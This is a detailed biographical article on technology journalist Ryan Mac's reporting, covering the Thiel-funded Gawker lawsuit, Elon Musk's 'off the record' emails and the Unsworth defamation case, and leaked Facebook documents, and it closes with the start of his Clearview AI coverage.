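# Ryan Mac's career in technology journalism: Forbes, BuzzFeed News and The New York Times

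## From Stanford to Forbes, and the Peter Thiel story

Ryan Mac is an American journalist who covers technology companies and the people who run them. He worked at Forbes from 2011 to 2017 and at BuzzFeed News from 2017 to 2021, and has been at The New York Times since July 2021. His career is notable mainly for a handful of stories that revealed what their subjects would have preferred to keep private. The first major one, in 2016, revealed that the investor Peter Thiel was secretly paying for a lawsuit against the media company Gawker.

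### The class list at Stanford

Mac arrived at Stanford University in 2007 planning to go to medical school and had never written for a newspaper. He joined the student paper, The Stanford Daily, at the end of his first year because someone in his dorm was doing it, he recalled in the paper's *Alumni Spotlight*, an interview from his BuzzFeed years. He stayed until 2011, first as a staff writer and then as an editor on the news and features desks, and wrote about music on the side. He also interned at the Half Moon Bay Review, the Orange County Register, the Bay Citizen, Bloomberg and The New York Times.

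One of the student stories Mac is proudest of came out of an investigative course taught by Mark Katches, editorial director of California Watch (a project of the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting). The students voted to look into a campus rumor that athletes had their own list of easy courses. The list existed, and Mac recalls that it was in Comic Sans. He wrote the story with Amy Julia Harris, and fourteen classmates shared the reporting credit.

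Mac, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Stanford athletes had access to list of ‘easy’ courses*, reported that the athletes' advising office had put out a quarterly list titled "courses of interest" since at least 2001. Stanford said athletes practice in the afternoon and need morning classes that count toward general education requirements. The student reporters found that 14 of the 40 classes on the winter quarter list met no such requirement, including "Beginning Improvising" and "Social Dances of North America III". The advisers had also left off nearly 200 other courses that online catalogs showed in the same hours. An adviser said the list dated from before Stanford had a searchable catalog, but students had been able to sort classes by time online for at least seven years.

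So the official rationale looked weak. The claim that the courses were "easy" had less evidence, since it relied on what athletes told the reporters, and the story gave no grades. The sheet also included introductory statistics and economics.

Mac remembers "getting into it with several deans" over the story, and some of the people in it objected too. Huwa and Slack (2011), writing in the Stanford Review, a rival student publication, gathered the complaints within about 48 hours. A professor denied having compared accommodations for athletes with those for students with disabilities, a comparison the story attributed to him. A rower said a reporter had recorded him without his consent. A staff member the Review did not name said Mac had presented the interview as class work and never mentioned publication. But Carly Villareal, captain of the women's crew team, said Mac had told her the story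 might run in the Daily, and Julie Lythcott-Haims, the dean of freshmen, said she knew the students hoped newspapers would pick it up.

Villareal stood by her remark that some of the classes were substantially easier, but said the story had left out her comment that most of them were legitimate. Lythcott-Haims disputed that the students' questions had ended the list, saying her office had already been considering phasing it out. Katches conceded that the reporters could have explained more fully where the story might appear, but he suspected that some sources were backing away from quotes that embarrassed them. The Daily and California Watch stood by the story, though California Watch was still reviewing the complaints when it said so. None of the critics denied that the list existed. Mac learned that a university "can be adversarial when it wants to be", even toward students.

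### Forbes

Mac joined Forbes in 2011 and worked on its annual list of billionaires before he began covering technology companies. Much of his writing there profiled people who had made a great deal of money, a traditional subject for the magazine. He interviewed top-earning DJs and profiled the heads of the drone makers DJI and Parrot.

In March 2015 Mac published a profile of Markus Persson, the creator of the video game Minecraft. In a passage that the blogger John Gruber (2015) quoted, Mac traces the sale of Persson's company to Microsoft back to June 2014, when Persson was at home with a cold, reading abuse from players angry about a newly enforced rule. Persson posted a 129-character tweet asking whether anyone wanted to buy his share. Mac followed Persson around for the profile, and Kotaku Australia's summary was that Persson was spending a ton of money and not doing much work.

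His later drone stories were about failures. In October 2016 he reported how 3D Robotics, which Forbes had called the most promising drone company in North America, spent nearly $100 million and laid off 150 people. In March 2017 he described how GoPro, the camera maker, rushed out a drone called Karma that began falling from the sky within days of its release.

*BuzzFeed hires tech reporter Mac from Forbes* (Roush, 2017) reprints a staff memo in which BuzzFeed's technology editor, John Paczkowski, listed these stories when the company hired Mac that year. The memo also credits Mac with "telling the real story of Silk Road", the online drug market. This work is easy to confuse with Andy Greenberg's exclusive Forbes interview with the market's operator, which is described on the history site Points. Mac's account of covering Elon Musk starts at BuzzFeed News in 2017. No Forbes story of his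 on Musk, Tesla or SpaceX has turned up, though as a reporter on the billionaires list he could easily have written a short one.

### The lawsuit and the tip

In 2012 Gawker, a New York gossip and news site founded by Nick Denton, published part of a video of the wrestler Hulk Hogan having sex with a friend's wife. Hogan, whose legal name was Terry Bollea, sued for invasion of privacy. In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded him a total of $140 million, and Gawker appealed. Kokalitcheva (2016) pointed out in *Investor Peter Thiel Rumored to Have Financed Hulk Hogan’s Lawsuit Against Gawker* that the award was enough to bankrupt the company.

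Hogan's lawyers had puzzled people close to Gawker by withdrawing the claim that would have obliged Gawker's insurer to pay. A plaintiff who wants money normally wants the insurer involved because it can pay, and Hogan was asking for more than Gawker's annual revenue. Ingram (2016), in *The Gawker vs. Hulk Hogan Case Just Got a Lot More Important*, thought the move made more sense as an attempt to ruin the company than to collect money. A risk consultant quoted in The New Republic had never seen a plaintiff do this on purpose.

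Denton came to suspect a hidden backer and told The New York Times, which published his suspicion on the evening of 23 May 2016. He said the idea that the money came from Silicon Valley was "nothing really more than a hunch". Techdirt's *Silicon Valley Billionaire Peter Thiel Accused Of Financing Hulk Hogan's Ridiculous Lawsuits* dismissed the Times piece as innuendo. Forbes published its story about 24 hours later, on 24 May.

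Mac reported the story with Matt Drange, who covered money and power in Silicon Valley from the magazine's San Francisco bureau. Drange had come from the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind Mac's class at Stanford. He told TheWrap the day after publication that the story began with a tip that "one or more prominent Silicon Valley names" had ties to the case. Drange said the work had started about a month earlier, while Mac later remembered keeping the idea in the back of his mind for a couple of months. Mac first thought it sounded absurd, then wondered, "even if it is true, how do I go about proving it?" Proving it mostly took a lot of phone calls. Drange said they confirmed Thiel's name only on Tuesday, the day they published.

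A tip like that is only a reason to start calling people. To print the claim, Mac and Drange needed sources who were in a position to know, and theirs would talk only if Forbes didn't name them. Reporters know who their anonymous sources are and can ask how they got the information and what they stand to gain from sharing it, then check it with someone else who ought to know. Readers get only a short description of the sources. The Forbes story, whose opening Daring Fireball's *Forbes* (2016) reproduced, described them as "people familiar with the situation who agreed to speak on condition of anonymity".

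On that basis, Mac and Drange wrote that Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early backer of Facebook, had "played a lead role in bankrolling the cases". They said it was unclear how he had become involved with Hogan and Hogan's lawyer, Charles Harder, and noted that paying for someone else's lawsuit is legal. Thiel's spokesperson declined to comment.

Forbes published the scoop online instead of holding it for the magazine. Its editor, Randall Lane, explained in Talking Biz News' *Why Forbes burned a print story and put its Thiel coverage online* that the story was moving fast and "belonged online immediately", even at some cost to newsstand sales. The print edition carried a longer account of how the funding came about.

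### No documents

Forbes published no contract, bank record or email to support its story. Business Insider noted in *Report claims billionaire investor Peter Thiel is secretly funding Hulk Hogan's lawsuit* that Forbes had cited only anonymous sources, and said it could not confirm the report independently. Fortune wrote in its headline that night that Thiel was "rumored" to be the backer. The Times soon reported the same story, also from anonymous sources, which made the claim more likely but gave readers nothing they could check. Drange replied that he and Mac were "100 percent confident in our sourcing", though a reporter who had been misled might have said the same.

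Thiel ended the argument within a day, telling Andrew Ross Sorkin of the Times on Wednesday, 25 May, that he had financed Hogan's case. He said $10 million was "roughly in the ballpark", according to a New York Post report in a collection of clippings from the Cato Institute. He also disclosed much more than Forbes had printed. The ABA Journal's *Lawyer-turned-entrepreneur admits he financed Hulk Hogan's Gawker suit* reports that Thiel had paid lawyers to look for people whom Gawker's stories had harmed, and was backing at least two current cases.

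Thiel's confirmation proved Mac and Drange right. It did less to answer the general complaint about anonymous sourcing, because Thiel could have kept declining to comment, and readers would then have had to take a well-sourced claim on trust. But he spoke only after Forbes had reported his role. The Times headlined its interview as Thiel revealing his secret war, and Gruber (2016) objected that Thiel had revealed nothing: "Forbes did." Gruber wrote that the funding would still be secret if it had been up to Thiel.

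The timing may also have mattered in court, because the story appeared hours before a Florida hearing on Gawker's request for a new trial. Frank LoMonte of the Student Press Law Center told Poynter (2016), the journalism institute, that the disclosure might help Gawker argue that the video had not truly upset Hogan, if an outsider had pushed him to sue when he was otherwise unmotivated. The judge still let the verdict stand that Wednesday.

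### Thiel's defense, and the case against him

Thiel's grievance went back to 2007, when Valleywag, a Gawker blog about Silicon Valley, outed him as gay. Two years later he called Valleywag "the Silicon Valley equivalent of Al Qaeda". He told the Times that his purpose was "less about revenge and more about specific deterrence", by which he meant stopping Gawker from bullying people when there was no public interest in it. Most of its targets could not afford to fight. Without his money, he argued, they would have accepted "a pittance" to settle, and he compared himself to a lawyer who takes a case for a share of the winnings. He counted the project among his greater philanthropic acts. He said he respected journalists and did not think fighting Gawker endangered them.

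Much of this is true. There are old common-law rules against paying for other people's lawsuits, such as champerty and barratry, but Ingram thought Thiel had probably broken none of them because a judge had already found merit in Hogan's case. LoMonte noted that outside money has long paid for civil rights suits. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor whom Stanford Law School quotes, said many academics favor such funding as "leveling the playing field".

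An investment firm that backs a lawsuit wants a profit, so a reasonable settlement offer will tempt it, but Thiel said he did not expect to make any money. Denton had tried several times to settle with Hogan and failed. Kevin Goldberg, a First Amendment lawyer who spoke to Poynter in general terms, said that when a backer does not care about the payout, the aim becomes to make the other side "twist in the wind for as long as possible". The plaintiff's lawyer gets paid regardless and has little reason to stop. Goldberg likened such cases to SLAPP suits, which people bring to silence a critic. Many states restrict SLAPP suits by statute, but no law stopped a rich man from paying for somebody else's suit against a publisher.

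Few publishers could have held out for long. In a Knight Foundation survey that Poynter cited, nearly two-thirds of editors said the news industry was less able to go to court over First Amendment issues than it had been ten years earlier, and nine in ten of those editors said money was the reason. Josh Marshall of the news site Talking Points Memo thought the power to destroy a publication anonymously and with unlimited funds was worse than the power to make huge political donations.

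Hogan may well have had a good claim, and he was entitled to help in bringing it, but that does not remove the objection to secrecy. While Thiel's role was hidden, Gawker did not know who was behind the lawsuit, and neither the jury nor the public could ask why Hogan had dropped the claim that Gawker's insurance would have covered. Mac and Drange ended that secrecy by reporting Thiel's role.

*Gawker's Founder Hits Back Against Peter Thiel Over Funding Lawsuits* (Rao, 2016) excerpted an open letter that Denton wrote to Thiel on 26 May. Denton promised Thiel "a dose of transparency" in return. He also argued that technology executives had thin skins because they were used to "acquiescent trade journalists" who went along with embargoes and enthused about new products. The argument was self-serving, coming from a man whose site had published a sex tape, but it was a fairly accurate description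 of much technology coverage at the time. Forbes, which published the story that exposed Thiel, was better known for celebrating billionaires.

### What became of Gawker

The exposure did not save Gawker, which declared bankruptcy in June 2016. In August, while the company awaited a court-ordered auction, Thiel wrote in the Times that he would gladly do it all again, according to *Billionaire Who Helped Bankrupt Gawker Says He Would Do It Again* (Ingram, 2016). Gawker.com closed that month. Gawker and Hogan had been in settlement talks since at least early August, and they settled in November for $31 million, less than a quarter of what the jury had awarded.

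The story brought Mac and Drange recognition. In the spring of 2017 they were finalists in the breaking news category of the Gerald Loeb Awards, the US prizes for business and financial journalism that UCLA administers. By the end of May, when Roush (2017) noted the nomination in *Forbes moves Drange to Trump business beat*, Drange had moved to covering the president's businesses and Mac was about to start at BuzzFeed News. A 2025 hiring announcement for Drange, which Roush (2025) carried, still mentioned the story.

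## Elon Musk's emails to BuzzFeed News

Mac joined BuzzFeed News in San Francisco as a senior technology reporter on 5 June 2017. BuzzFeed News was the journalism arm of BuzzFeed, a website known for quizzes and lists. It was still expanding in 2017, with 20 people on its technology team. BuzzFeed shut it down in May 2023, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, which records legal action against journalists. John Paczkowski, the editor who hired Mac partly because of the Thiel story, wanted him to cover what the memo that Roush reprinted called "the nexus of power, wealth and technology".

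Mac told Poynter that he would rather write about "how the next tech billionaire is taking down a newspaper", or about two co-founders suing each other, than cover "the next app launch off of a press release". Journalists call this accountability reporting, which examines how companies and people use their power.

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was an obvious subject for Mac. Mac told The Stanford Daily that Tesla was in a difficult period and Musk was using Twitter to lash out at journalists and nearly everyone else. He said he and his colleagues reported a lot on how Musk treated his own communications staff because they thought it showed how he saw the world.

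When Reveal News reported that Tesla had left some of its most serious injuries off mandatory reports, Musk accused big media companies of "holier-than-thou hypocrisy", as quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Rips Holier Than Thou Big Media*. He also cultivated pro-Tesla bloggers and used them to goad the mainstream press, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s complicated relationship with the media*. By October 2020, Tesla had reportedly disbanded its public relations department. Fortune's *Does Elon Musk even need a PR department* (2020) noted that the New York Post asked the company to confirm this and got no answer.

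### The cave rescue

In June and July 2018, floodwater trapped twelve boys and their soccer coach in the Tham Luang cave in northern Thailand. Vernon Unsworth, a 63-year-old British caver who spent part of each year nearby, had explored and mapped some of the cave. He advised Thai navy divers on where the boys might be and recommended calling in the British divers who helped bring them out, but he did not dive during the rescue himself. Musk had his companies build miniature submarines for the rescue, but the divers did not use them.

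On 13 July Unsworth told CNN that the submarine was a "PR stunt" with "absolutely no chance of working", and that Musk could "stick his submarine where it hurts". Two days later Musk called him "pedo guy" on Twitter and added, "Bet ya a signed dollar it's true." He deleted the tweets and apologized on 18 July.

On 28 August, Musk asked another Twitter user whether it wasn't strange that Unsworth hadn't sued. Unsworth's lawyer, L. Lin Wood, responded by posting a letter he had sent Musk on 6 August, in which he said he was preparing a libel complaint.

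### What Musk wrote

Mac emailed Musk on the morning of 29 August to ask about the letter. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re* (2019) sets out the exchange that followed. Musk replied within the hour, asking whether Mac had "even bothered to research basic facts". BuzzFeed News ran Mac's story about the letter that day, and on 30 August Mac wrote again to follow up on those facts.

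Musk's answer that evening began "Off the record". He told Mac to call people in Thailand and "stop defending child rapists, you fucking asshole". He alleged that Unsworth had moved to Chiang Rai for a child bride of about 12, and that most of the dive team had refused to spend time with him. Of the threatened lawsuit, he wrote, "I fucking hope he sues me." Half an hour later he sent a second email headed "On background", which usually means a reporter can use the information without naming its source. He said he had heard that Unsworth "was banned from the site", and he attached a letter of thanks from the Thai prime minister.

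Mac and two colleagues called people, more or less as Musk had told them to. BuzzFeed News reported that Unsworth's longtime girlfriend, Woranan Ratrawiphukkun, said she was 40 and had been with him for more than seven years. The reporters could not immediately find a criminal record for him in Britain. A Thai immigration official said that a foreigner found guilty of a crime in Thailand would probably not get a visa renewed. The last two points don't prove much, since people can commit crimes without being convicted.

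The reporters had much better evidence about the rescue. Rick Stanton, one of the British divers, said Unsworth had worked there throughout and "was never kicked off site by anyone". Richard Harris, an Australian who helped sedate the boys before the divers brought them out, called him "absolutely vital to the mission". Musk had also written that the legal threat "magically appeared" only after he raised the subject, but Wood showed BuzzFeed News that he had emailed the letter to Musk's SpaceX office more than three weeks earlier. Musk was wrong on these points, which were the easiest to check, and he offered no evidence for his other claims.

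On 4 September Mac told Musk that he "didn't agree for the conversation to be off the record" and asked whether Musk had any evidence for the accusations. Musk replied that they hadn't had a conversation. He said he had sent a clearly labeled email, and if Mac wanted to publish it and "destroy your journalistic credibility, that's up to you". Mac offered to go off the record from then on if Musk would answer specific questions. Musk sent another message with the same label, suggesting that Mac ask Unsworth about his years in Thailand.

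BuzzFeed News published the story that evening, with both August emails in full. Mac wrote to Musk again to say he would still talk on any terms "as long as we set them beforehand". Musk replied, "Get lost, you creep."

### Whether the label counted

BuzzFeed News told its readers that "a conversation is off the record only if both parties agree to the terms". Mac has since also described going off the record as a two-way agreement, one that Musk tried to make by himself.

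Ordinary newsroom practice supports Mac's position. Penenberg's *NYU Journalism Handbook for Students* (2020) treats every conversation as on the record unless the source asks otherwise and the reporter explicitly agrees beforehand. NBCU Academy, NBCUniversal's journalism training program, also tells reporters that they must agree in advance. AP guidelines call for setting explicit ground rules before any interview in which the source expects some anonymity.

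The rule makes sense because a reporter who goes off the record gives up the right to publish, and only the reporter can agree to that. If a source could decide it alone by labeling a message "off the record," anyone could accuse a private person of a terrible crime in messages to reporters without the public finding out who was doing it. The reporters had looked into Musk's accusation and found nothing to support it. If they had been bound by his label, readers would not have learned that the head of Tesla was still making the accusation after apologizing for it.

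Musk had some grounds for treating the emails as off the record. He said in a sworn declaration that he had sent reporters off-the-record information many times, and that they had always honored the label whether or not they had agreed to it first. BuzzFeed News's ethics guide keeps interviews on the record "until a reporter agrees" otherwise, but his lawyers found that BuzzFeed News added that sentence on 2 November 2018, two months after the emails. *Elon Musk Says ‘I’m a F\*\*\*ing Idiot’ in Latest Twist* (Roberts, 2019) quoted a message in which Musk told a PR agent that his intention with BuzzFeed was "to have them investigate and come to their own conclusions".

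The late addition to the guide doesn't necessarily mean the rule was new, because newsrooms can follow a rule for years without writing it down. PR Daily's *A tough lesson in ‘off the record’ requests* reports that the New York Times's written manuals did not expressly require a reporter's agreement, though a spokesman for the paper said that attribution is "mutually agreed, not unilaterally declared". Musk's past experience is better evidence than the late addition, but it only shows what he expected, not that Mac had promised him anything.

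Email makes the rule harder to apply. In conversation, a reporter can refuse the terms before hearing the information, but Musk put the "off the record" label and the accusation in the same message, so Mac had no chance to refuse. Musk could still have asked first and waited for an answer. Penenberg suggests some leeway for people who aren't used to reporters, but Musk, by his own account, was very used to them.

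A similar dispute came up in 2021, when Alex Thompson of Politico published an email that the Washington Post columnist Jennifer Rubin had sent with the heading "OFF THE RECORD". Poynter's *Off the record* concluded that Thompson had broken no rule, but said that some people might find it "a little shady" and that deleting the email might have been the decent thing to do. BuzzFeed News had a much stronger reason to publish, because Rubin's email was a mildly whiny complaint about Politico's coverage, while Musk was accusing a named man of raping children.

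Publishing the emails still harmed Unsworth, because it put a lurid accusation in front of far more people than Musk had sent it to. BuzzFeed News printed Unsworth's denial and the results of its own checks alongside them. If it had summarized the emails instead, readers would have had to trust the summary, as they had to trust the anonymous sources in Mac's Thiel story.

Musk came to regret writing to Mac. Jeff Nesbit, who ran an environmental communications nonprofit, warned one of Musk's consultants that "one or two more of these" would bring a no-confidence vote from Tesla's big investors. Musk agreed with the criticism and called the exchange "one of the dumbest things I've ever done", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Musk’s top advisors urged Twitter break after cave diver attack* (2019).

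### The lawsuit and the subpoenas

Unsworth sued Musk for defamation in the US District Court for the Central District of California on 17 September 2018, less than two weeks after the story. He sued over both the July tweets and the emails to Mac. In the court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2019), Judge Stephen Wilson explained how the law treated the tweets and the emails differently.

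In California, sending a defamatory statement to a single person counts as publishing it, so Musk could be liable just for emailing Mac, even with the emails marked "off the record." He would also be liable for the BuzzFeed News story only if he could reasonably have foreseen that Mac would publish the emails. The label was evidence that he hadn't foreseen it, but Wilson did not think it settled the question and left that to a jury.

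Wilson also ruled that Unsworth was a private figure for the purposes of the suit, because pedophilia had nothing to do with the public argument he had joined about the rescue and the submarine. Unsworth therefore had to prove only that Musk had been careless about the truth. A public figure would have had to prove that Musk knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

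Musk's lawyers wanted to question Mac under oath about how he and BuzzFeed News handled off-the-record requests. They subpoenaed him on 26 August 2019, and Unsworth's lawyers did the same on 6 September. Mac asked a court to throw out both subpoenas, arguing that Musk wanted a hostile deposition "for no reason other than to retaliate" (Roush, 2019, *BuzzFeed alleges that Musk is intimidating one of its reporters*).

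Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley threw out Musk's subpoena on 28 October. She reasoned that the issue was whether Musk had expected publication, and that Mac's private understanding of the rules was irrelevant because he had never shared it with Musk. She allowed Unsworth's lawyers to ask Mac only whether he and Musk had communicated in any other way and whether BuzzFeed News had published the emails.

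Corley limited Musk's lawyers to the same two topics on cross-examination. They had proposed asking about bonuses for popular articles, among other things, and she wrote that the record "suggests Mr. Musk feels animus" toward Mac. (Musk suspended Mac's Twitter account in 2022, after buying the company.) The ruling favored Mac but did not decide whether the emails had been off the record. In the end, neither side deposed Mac.

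### The verdict

Wilson noted that by the time of the trial, Musk did not contest that his accusations were false, including the claims about child rape and a 12-year-old bride. Roberts reported that, according to Unsworth's lawyers, his partner was 32 when the couple met. Musk had paid a private investigator $50,000 to look into Unsworth, but the investigator never collected the $10,000 bonus offered for confirming wrongdoing.

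Days before the trial, Unsworth stopped seeking damages over the emails. Bangkok Post's *Musk's trial over 'pedo guy' tweet narrowed* (2019) reported that his lawyers could still use them as evidence of Musk's state of mind when he wrote the tweets. The decision was odd because the emails were far more explicit than the tweets. Musk had argued that if the emails defamed anyone, BuzzFeed was responsible because it had published them. Techdirt's *The Subtweet Defense Wins* (2019) suggested that Unsworth's lawyers may have wanted to avoid arguing over that claim.

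The jury therefore had to decide the case on the tweets. Unsworth had to prove that they were false, that Musk had not taken reasonable care over the truth, and that people would reasonably have understood them to mean Unsworth was a pedophile. Musk maintained that "pedo guy" was a common insult in South Africa, where he grew up. He implied that he had only meant a creepy old man, which would have been much harder to argue about the email.

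The jury found for Musk on 6 December 2019. Techdirt credited the "subtweet defense" (a subtweet is a post about someone that doesn't name them), and Musk's July tweets had not named Unsworth. The verdict meant that Unsworth had failed to prove that the tweets defamed him, but it did not establish that the accusations were true. The jurors did not have to decide whether the emails to Mac were defamatory.

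## Leaked documents from Facebook and Clearview AI

Musk had emailed Mac directly, but much of Mac's other well-known work at BuzzFeed News came from records that companies had meant to keep private. These were posts from Facebook's employee message board and the client records of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Mac could quote from them, which he couldn't do in the Thiel story, but a leaked post may reflect only its author's opinion, and the author usually hasn't agreed to publication.

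### The growth memo

Mac published the first big Facebook leak on 29 March 2018 with Charlie Warzel and Alex Kantrowitz. *Growth at Any Cost* (Mac, Warzel and Kantrowitz, 2018) printed the full text of a post that Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, had written for employees in June 2016. Bosworth was one of chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's longest-serving deputies.

Bosworth called the post "The Ugly". He argued that connecting people was so valuable that "all the work we do in growth is justified", including "questionable contact importing practices" and whatever Facebook might someday have to do in China. He accepted that people could get killed: "Maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools." A former employee who was unhappy about Facebook's lack of accountability brought the post to light while the company was already in a scandal over outsiders' misuse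 of its users' data.

Facebook had no comment ready when the story was published. Bosworth then tweeted that he didn't agree with the post and had written it to start a debate. Zuckerberg said that most people at Facebook, himself included, had strongly disagreed with it, and that "we've never believed the ends justify the means".

One former employee called the memo among Bosworth's least popular posts, while a former senior executive said it was "super popular internally". So the memo is good evidence that a senior executive had thought about these deaths and put the argument to the staff, but weaker evidence that the argument guided Facebook's decisions. Bosworth also wrote, however, that Facebook wouldn't be half its size "without pushing the envelope on growth", a claim about how the company had behaved that is harder to dismiss as provocation.

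Within two days, Facebook employees were deleting old comments and messages that might look bad, according to *Facebook Employees Are Reportedly Deleting Controversial Internal Messages* (Morris, 2018).

### Dissent in 2020

Many more documents came out in 2020. Mac now worked mostly with Craig Silverman, a specialist in online misinformation who had won a prize in 2013 for articles on how journalists spread unconfirmed reports.

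Their July 2020 story, *Hurting People at Scale*, took its title from a warning by Max Wang, a software engineer who was leaving Facebook after more than seven years. Wang had posted a 24-minute video for colleagues criticizing the company's leaders. The main grievance was Facebook's decision to leave up a post by President Trump that included the phrase "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", written during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Twitter put the same message behind a warning label, but Zuckerberg said Facebook's rules allowed discussion of the state's use of force.

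Mac and Silverman had interviews, recordings of Zuckerberg and dozens of internal documents. In one employee poll, about 1,000 people said Facebook had been wrong about both this post and an earlier one on voting. Employees chose whether to answer that poll, and angry ones may have been more likely to, so it proves little about the whole staff. Facebook's own weekly surveys are better evidence. On 1 June, about 45% of those surveyed agreed that the company was making the world better, down some 25 points in a week. Confidence in its leadership fell by 30 points, to around 44%, and was still about that low in July.

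The documents also let the reporters check what Zuckerberg told his staff. In June, Facebook removed a Trump campaign ad containing a triangle that the Nazis had used to mark political prisoners, and Zuckerberg said the decision was "not a particularly close call". But at least nine employees had reported the ad and been told it broke no rule. Facebook removed it only after The Washington Post asked about it, more than 12 hours after employees first flagged it.

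Facebook replied that it applied its public policies as evenly as it could, and that "groups of people, even employees" would always find some decisions inconsistent. It pointed to its consultations with outside experts and its new independent oversight board. That is a fair answer to complaints about borderline posts, but it doesn't explain why a reporter's question succeeded after nine employees' reports had failed.

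In August, Silverman and Mac reported on a senior engineer who had collected cases of Facebook employees helping prominent conservatives get fact-checks removed from their posts. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Fired an Employee Who Collected Evidence of Right-Wing Pages* (2020) quotes them as writing that Facebook had taken down his post for violating its "respectful communication policy". Employees then lost access to the internal records he had cited. Facebook fired him that week, according to another passage quoted by the blog onfocus (2020). The sequence looks bad for the company, though it doesn't prove that Facebook fired him over the post.

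### Sophie Zhang's memo

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist who looked for fake accounts and fake "likes" on Facebook. The company fired her in September 2020, and on her last day she posted a 6,600-word memo for her colleagues. Silverman, Mac and Pranav Dixit, a BuzzFeed News reporter in Delhi, obtained it.

Zhang wrote that she had found thousands of fake accounts and pages promoting the president of Honduras, and that his marketing team had openly admitted organizing the activity. BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook's leaders took nine months to act, and that the operators were back within two weeks. In Azerbaijan, where the ruling party used fake accounts to harass the opposition, Facebook began investigating a year after Zhang reported the problem. She also described removing a network of more than a thousand actors who were trying to influence an election in Delhi, an operation Facebook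 never disclosed to the public.

Zhang blamed these results on a lack of resources and "slapdash and haphazard accidents" rather than bad intent, and said Facebook put the United States and Western Europe first. As a mid-level employee, she therefore had to decide, often in her spare time, which countries would get help. "I know that I have blood on my hands by now," she wrote. She had found fake activity in Bolivia and Ecuador but set it aside because she had too much else to do.

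According to the memo, a leader in Zhang's organization told her that if the problems she worked on had mattered, they would have become a "press fire". The case of the Trump ad is consistent with this, as is one from July, when Facebook told an employee who had reported a white nationalist group's ad that it was acceptable, then removed the ad after BuzzFeed News asked about it. People could in effect appeal Facebook's moderation decisions through reporters, but this did not help those in countries that American reporters seldom covered.

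Liz Bourgeois, a Facebook spokesperson, said the company's specialized teams had removed more than 100 networks engaged in "coordinated inauthentic behavior". She said Facebook investigated each issue carefully, including those Zhang had raised, before acting or making public claims. Her statement did not address the delays in Honduras and Azerbaijan. Much of the story relies on Zhang's word, though the reporters found some support for it. A former Facebook engineer vouched for her work, and a scholar who studies Azerbaijan said Zhang's account matched her own experience.

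Zhang had not wanted any of this published. She feared distracting Facebook from the coming US election and worried about her own safety, and she declined to talk to the reporters. They named her and quoted the parts they considered clearly in the public interest, leaving out personal information. This was a harder decision than publishing Musk's emails, because Zhang had just lost her job and had turned down $64,000 in severance to speak freely to her colleagues. But governments were deceiving their own citizens, and Facebook had not disclosed everything it knew. Zhang later chose to speak publicly, which makes the decision easier to accept, though the reporters couldn't have known she would. Fortune (2021) published an account of her experience.

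### The Kenosha event page

On 25 August 2020, during protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin, over the police shooting of Jacob Blake, 17-year-old Kyle Rittenhouse shot three people, killing two. A jury acquitted him in 2021 after he argued self-defense. Earlier on the day of the shootings, a self-described militia, the Kenosha Guard, had used a Facebook event page to call armed people into the city. Facebook had banned such militias six days before.

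Zuckerberg told employees that leaving the page up had been "an operational mistake", because the contractors who reviewed complaints didn't know how certain militias operated. Fortune (2020) reported that he gave a public explanation the next day. Mac and Silverman then obtained an internal report showing that users had flagged the event at least 455 times, 66% of all reports about events that day. The next most reported event had 18 reports. BuzzFeed News found that all four moderators who reviewed the page had cleared it, as had several automated reviews. A Facebook spokesperson declined to comment.

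A second story, BuzzFeed News's account of how Facebook handled the complaints, was more damaging. Facebook had told the press and its own staff that it removed the event, but an employee pointed out on the internal board that "this is not true". The organizer had deleted the event hours before Facebook took down the militia's main page. Bourgeois conceded this and apologized.

Facebook also said Rittenhouse had not followed the Kenosha Guard's page or signed up for the event. A Wisconsin woman who had reported the group replied that anybody could see a public event without signing up. The two stories showed that Facebook failed to enforce a new rule on the day it was most needed and then took credit for a removal it hadn't made, but they did not establish that the page drew Rittenhouse to Kenosha.

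### The prizes, and Mac's own view

The Facebook stories won two awards. One was the 2019 Mirror Award, which Syracuse University's Newhouse School gives for reporting on the media industry. Newhouse School's *Past Winners* lists eight recipients: Mac, Warzel, Kantrowitz, Dixit, Megha Rajagopalan, Aisha Nazim, Miles O'Brien and Cameron Hickey. The entry covers the Bosworth story, "How WhatsApp Destroyed A Village" and "'We Had To Stop Facebook': When Anti-Muslim Violence Goes Viral".

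Mac and Silverman won the 2020 George Polk Award for business reporting, one of the best-known prizes in American journalism. In announcing it, Long Island University (2021) credited them with showing "how Facebook exposes the public to disinformation, fraud and violence". The university cited their reporting that Facebook had been slow to remove extremist content, fired the engineer and disregarded Zhang's warnings, as well as their reporting on the Kenosha page. It said Facebook had "ignored" the 455 requests, but Mac and Silverman had reported something worse, that moderators read the page and approved it.

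In early 2021, soon after the attack on the US Capitol, Mac told The Stanford Daily that these companies had gained an incredible amount of power and wealth, and that Rodrigo Duterte's rise in the Philippines had shown what a politician could do with Facebook. He doubted the companies had ever foreseen someone as powerful as Trump using their services to encourage an insurrection. But he thought they were starting to accept a responsibility "to uphold democratic principles" and to stop an authoritarian from using Facebook to undermine those principles.

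Zuckerberg had argued the previous May that private companies shouldn't be the "arbiter of truth". The objection has some force, because somebody has to decide who counts as an authoritarian, and few people would want Zuckerberg to do it. It matters most for Trump's posts, where people disagreed about what the rules should be. It doesn't excuse Facebook in Kenosha or Honduras, where its rules already prohibited what was happening.

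### Clearview AI

Kashmir Hill of The New York Times revealed Clearview AI to the public in January 2020. The company, whose investors included Peter Thiel, had copied more than three billion photos from Facebook, YouTube and other websites. Fortune explained that March that when a customer uploads a picture of a face, the software finds other photos of the same person and links to the pages they came from. A police officer could use it to identify a stranger who had never been arrested.

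Mac covered Clearview AI with his BuzzFeed colleagues Caroline Haskins and Logan McDonald. Haskins had previously reported on Amazon's dealings with police over its Ring doorbell cameras for Motherboard, Vice's technology site. She and Mac shared a byline on at least half a dozen Clearview stories in 2020 and 2021. Omidyar Network's *Caroline Haskins* describes her as a freelance reporter in New York and a reporter in residence at the organization, working on government surveillance among other subjects. She has also worked for Business Insider and written for WIRED and The Guardian.

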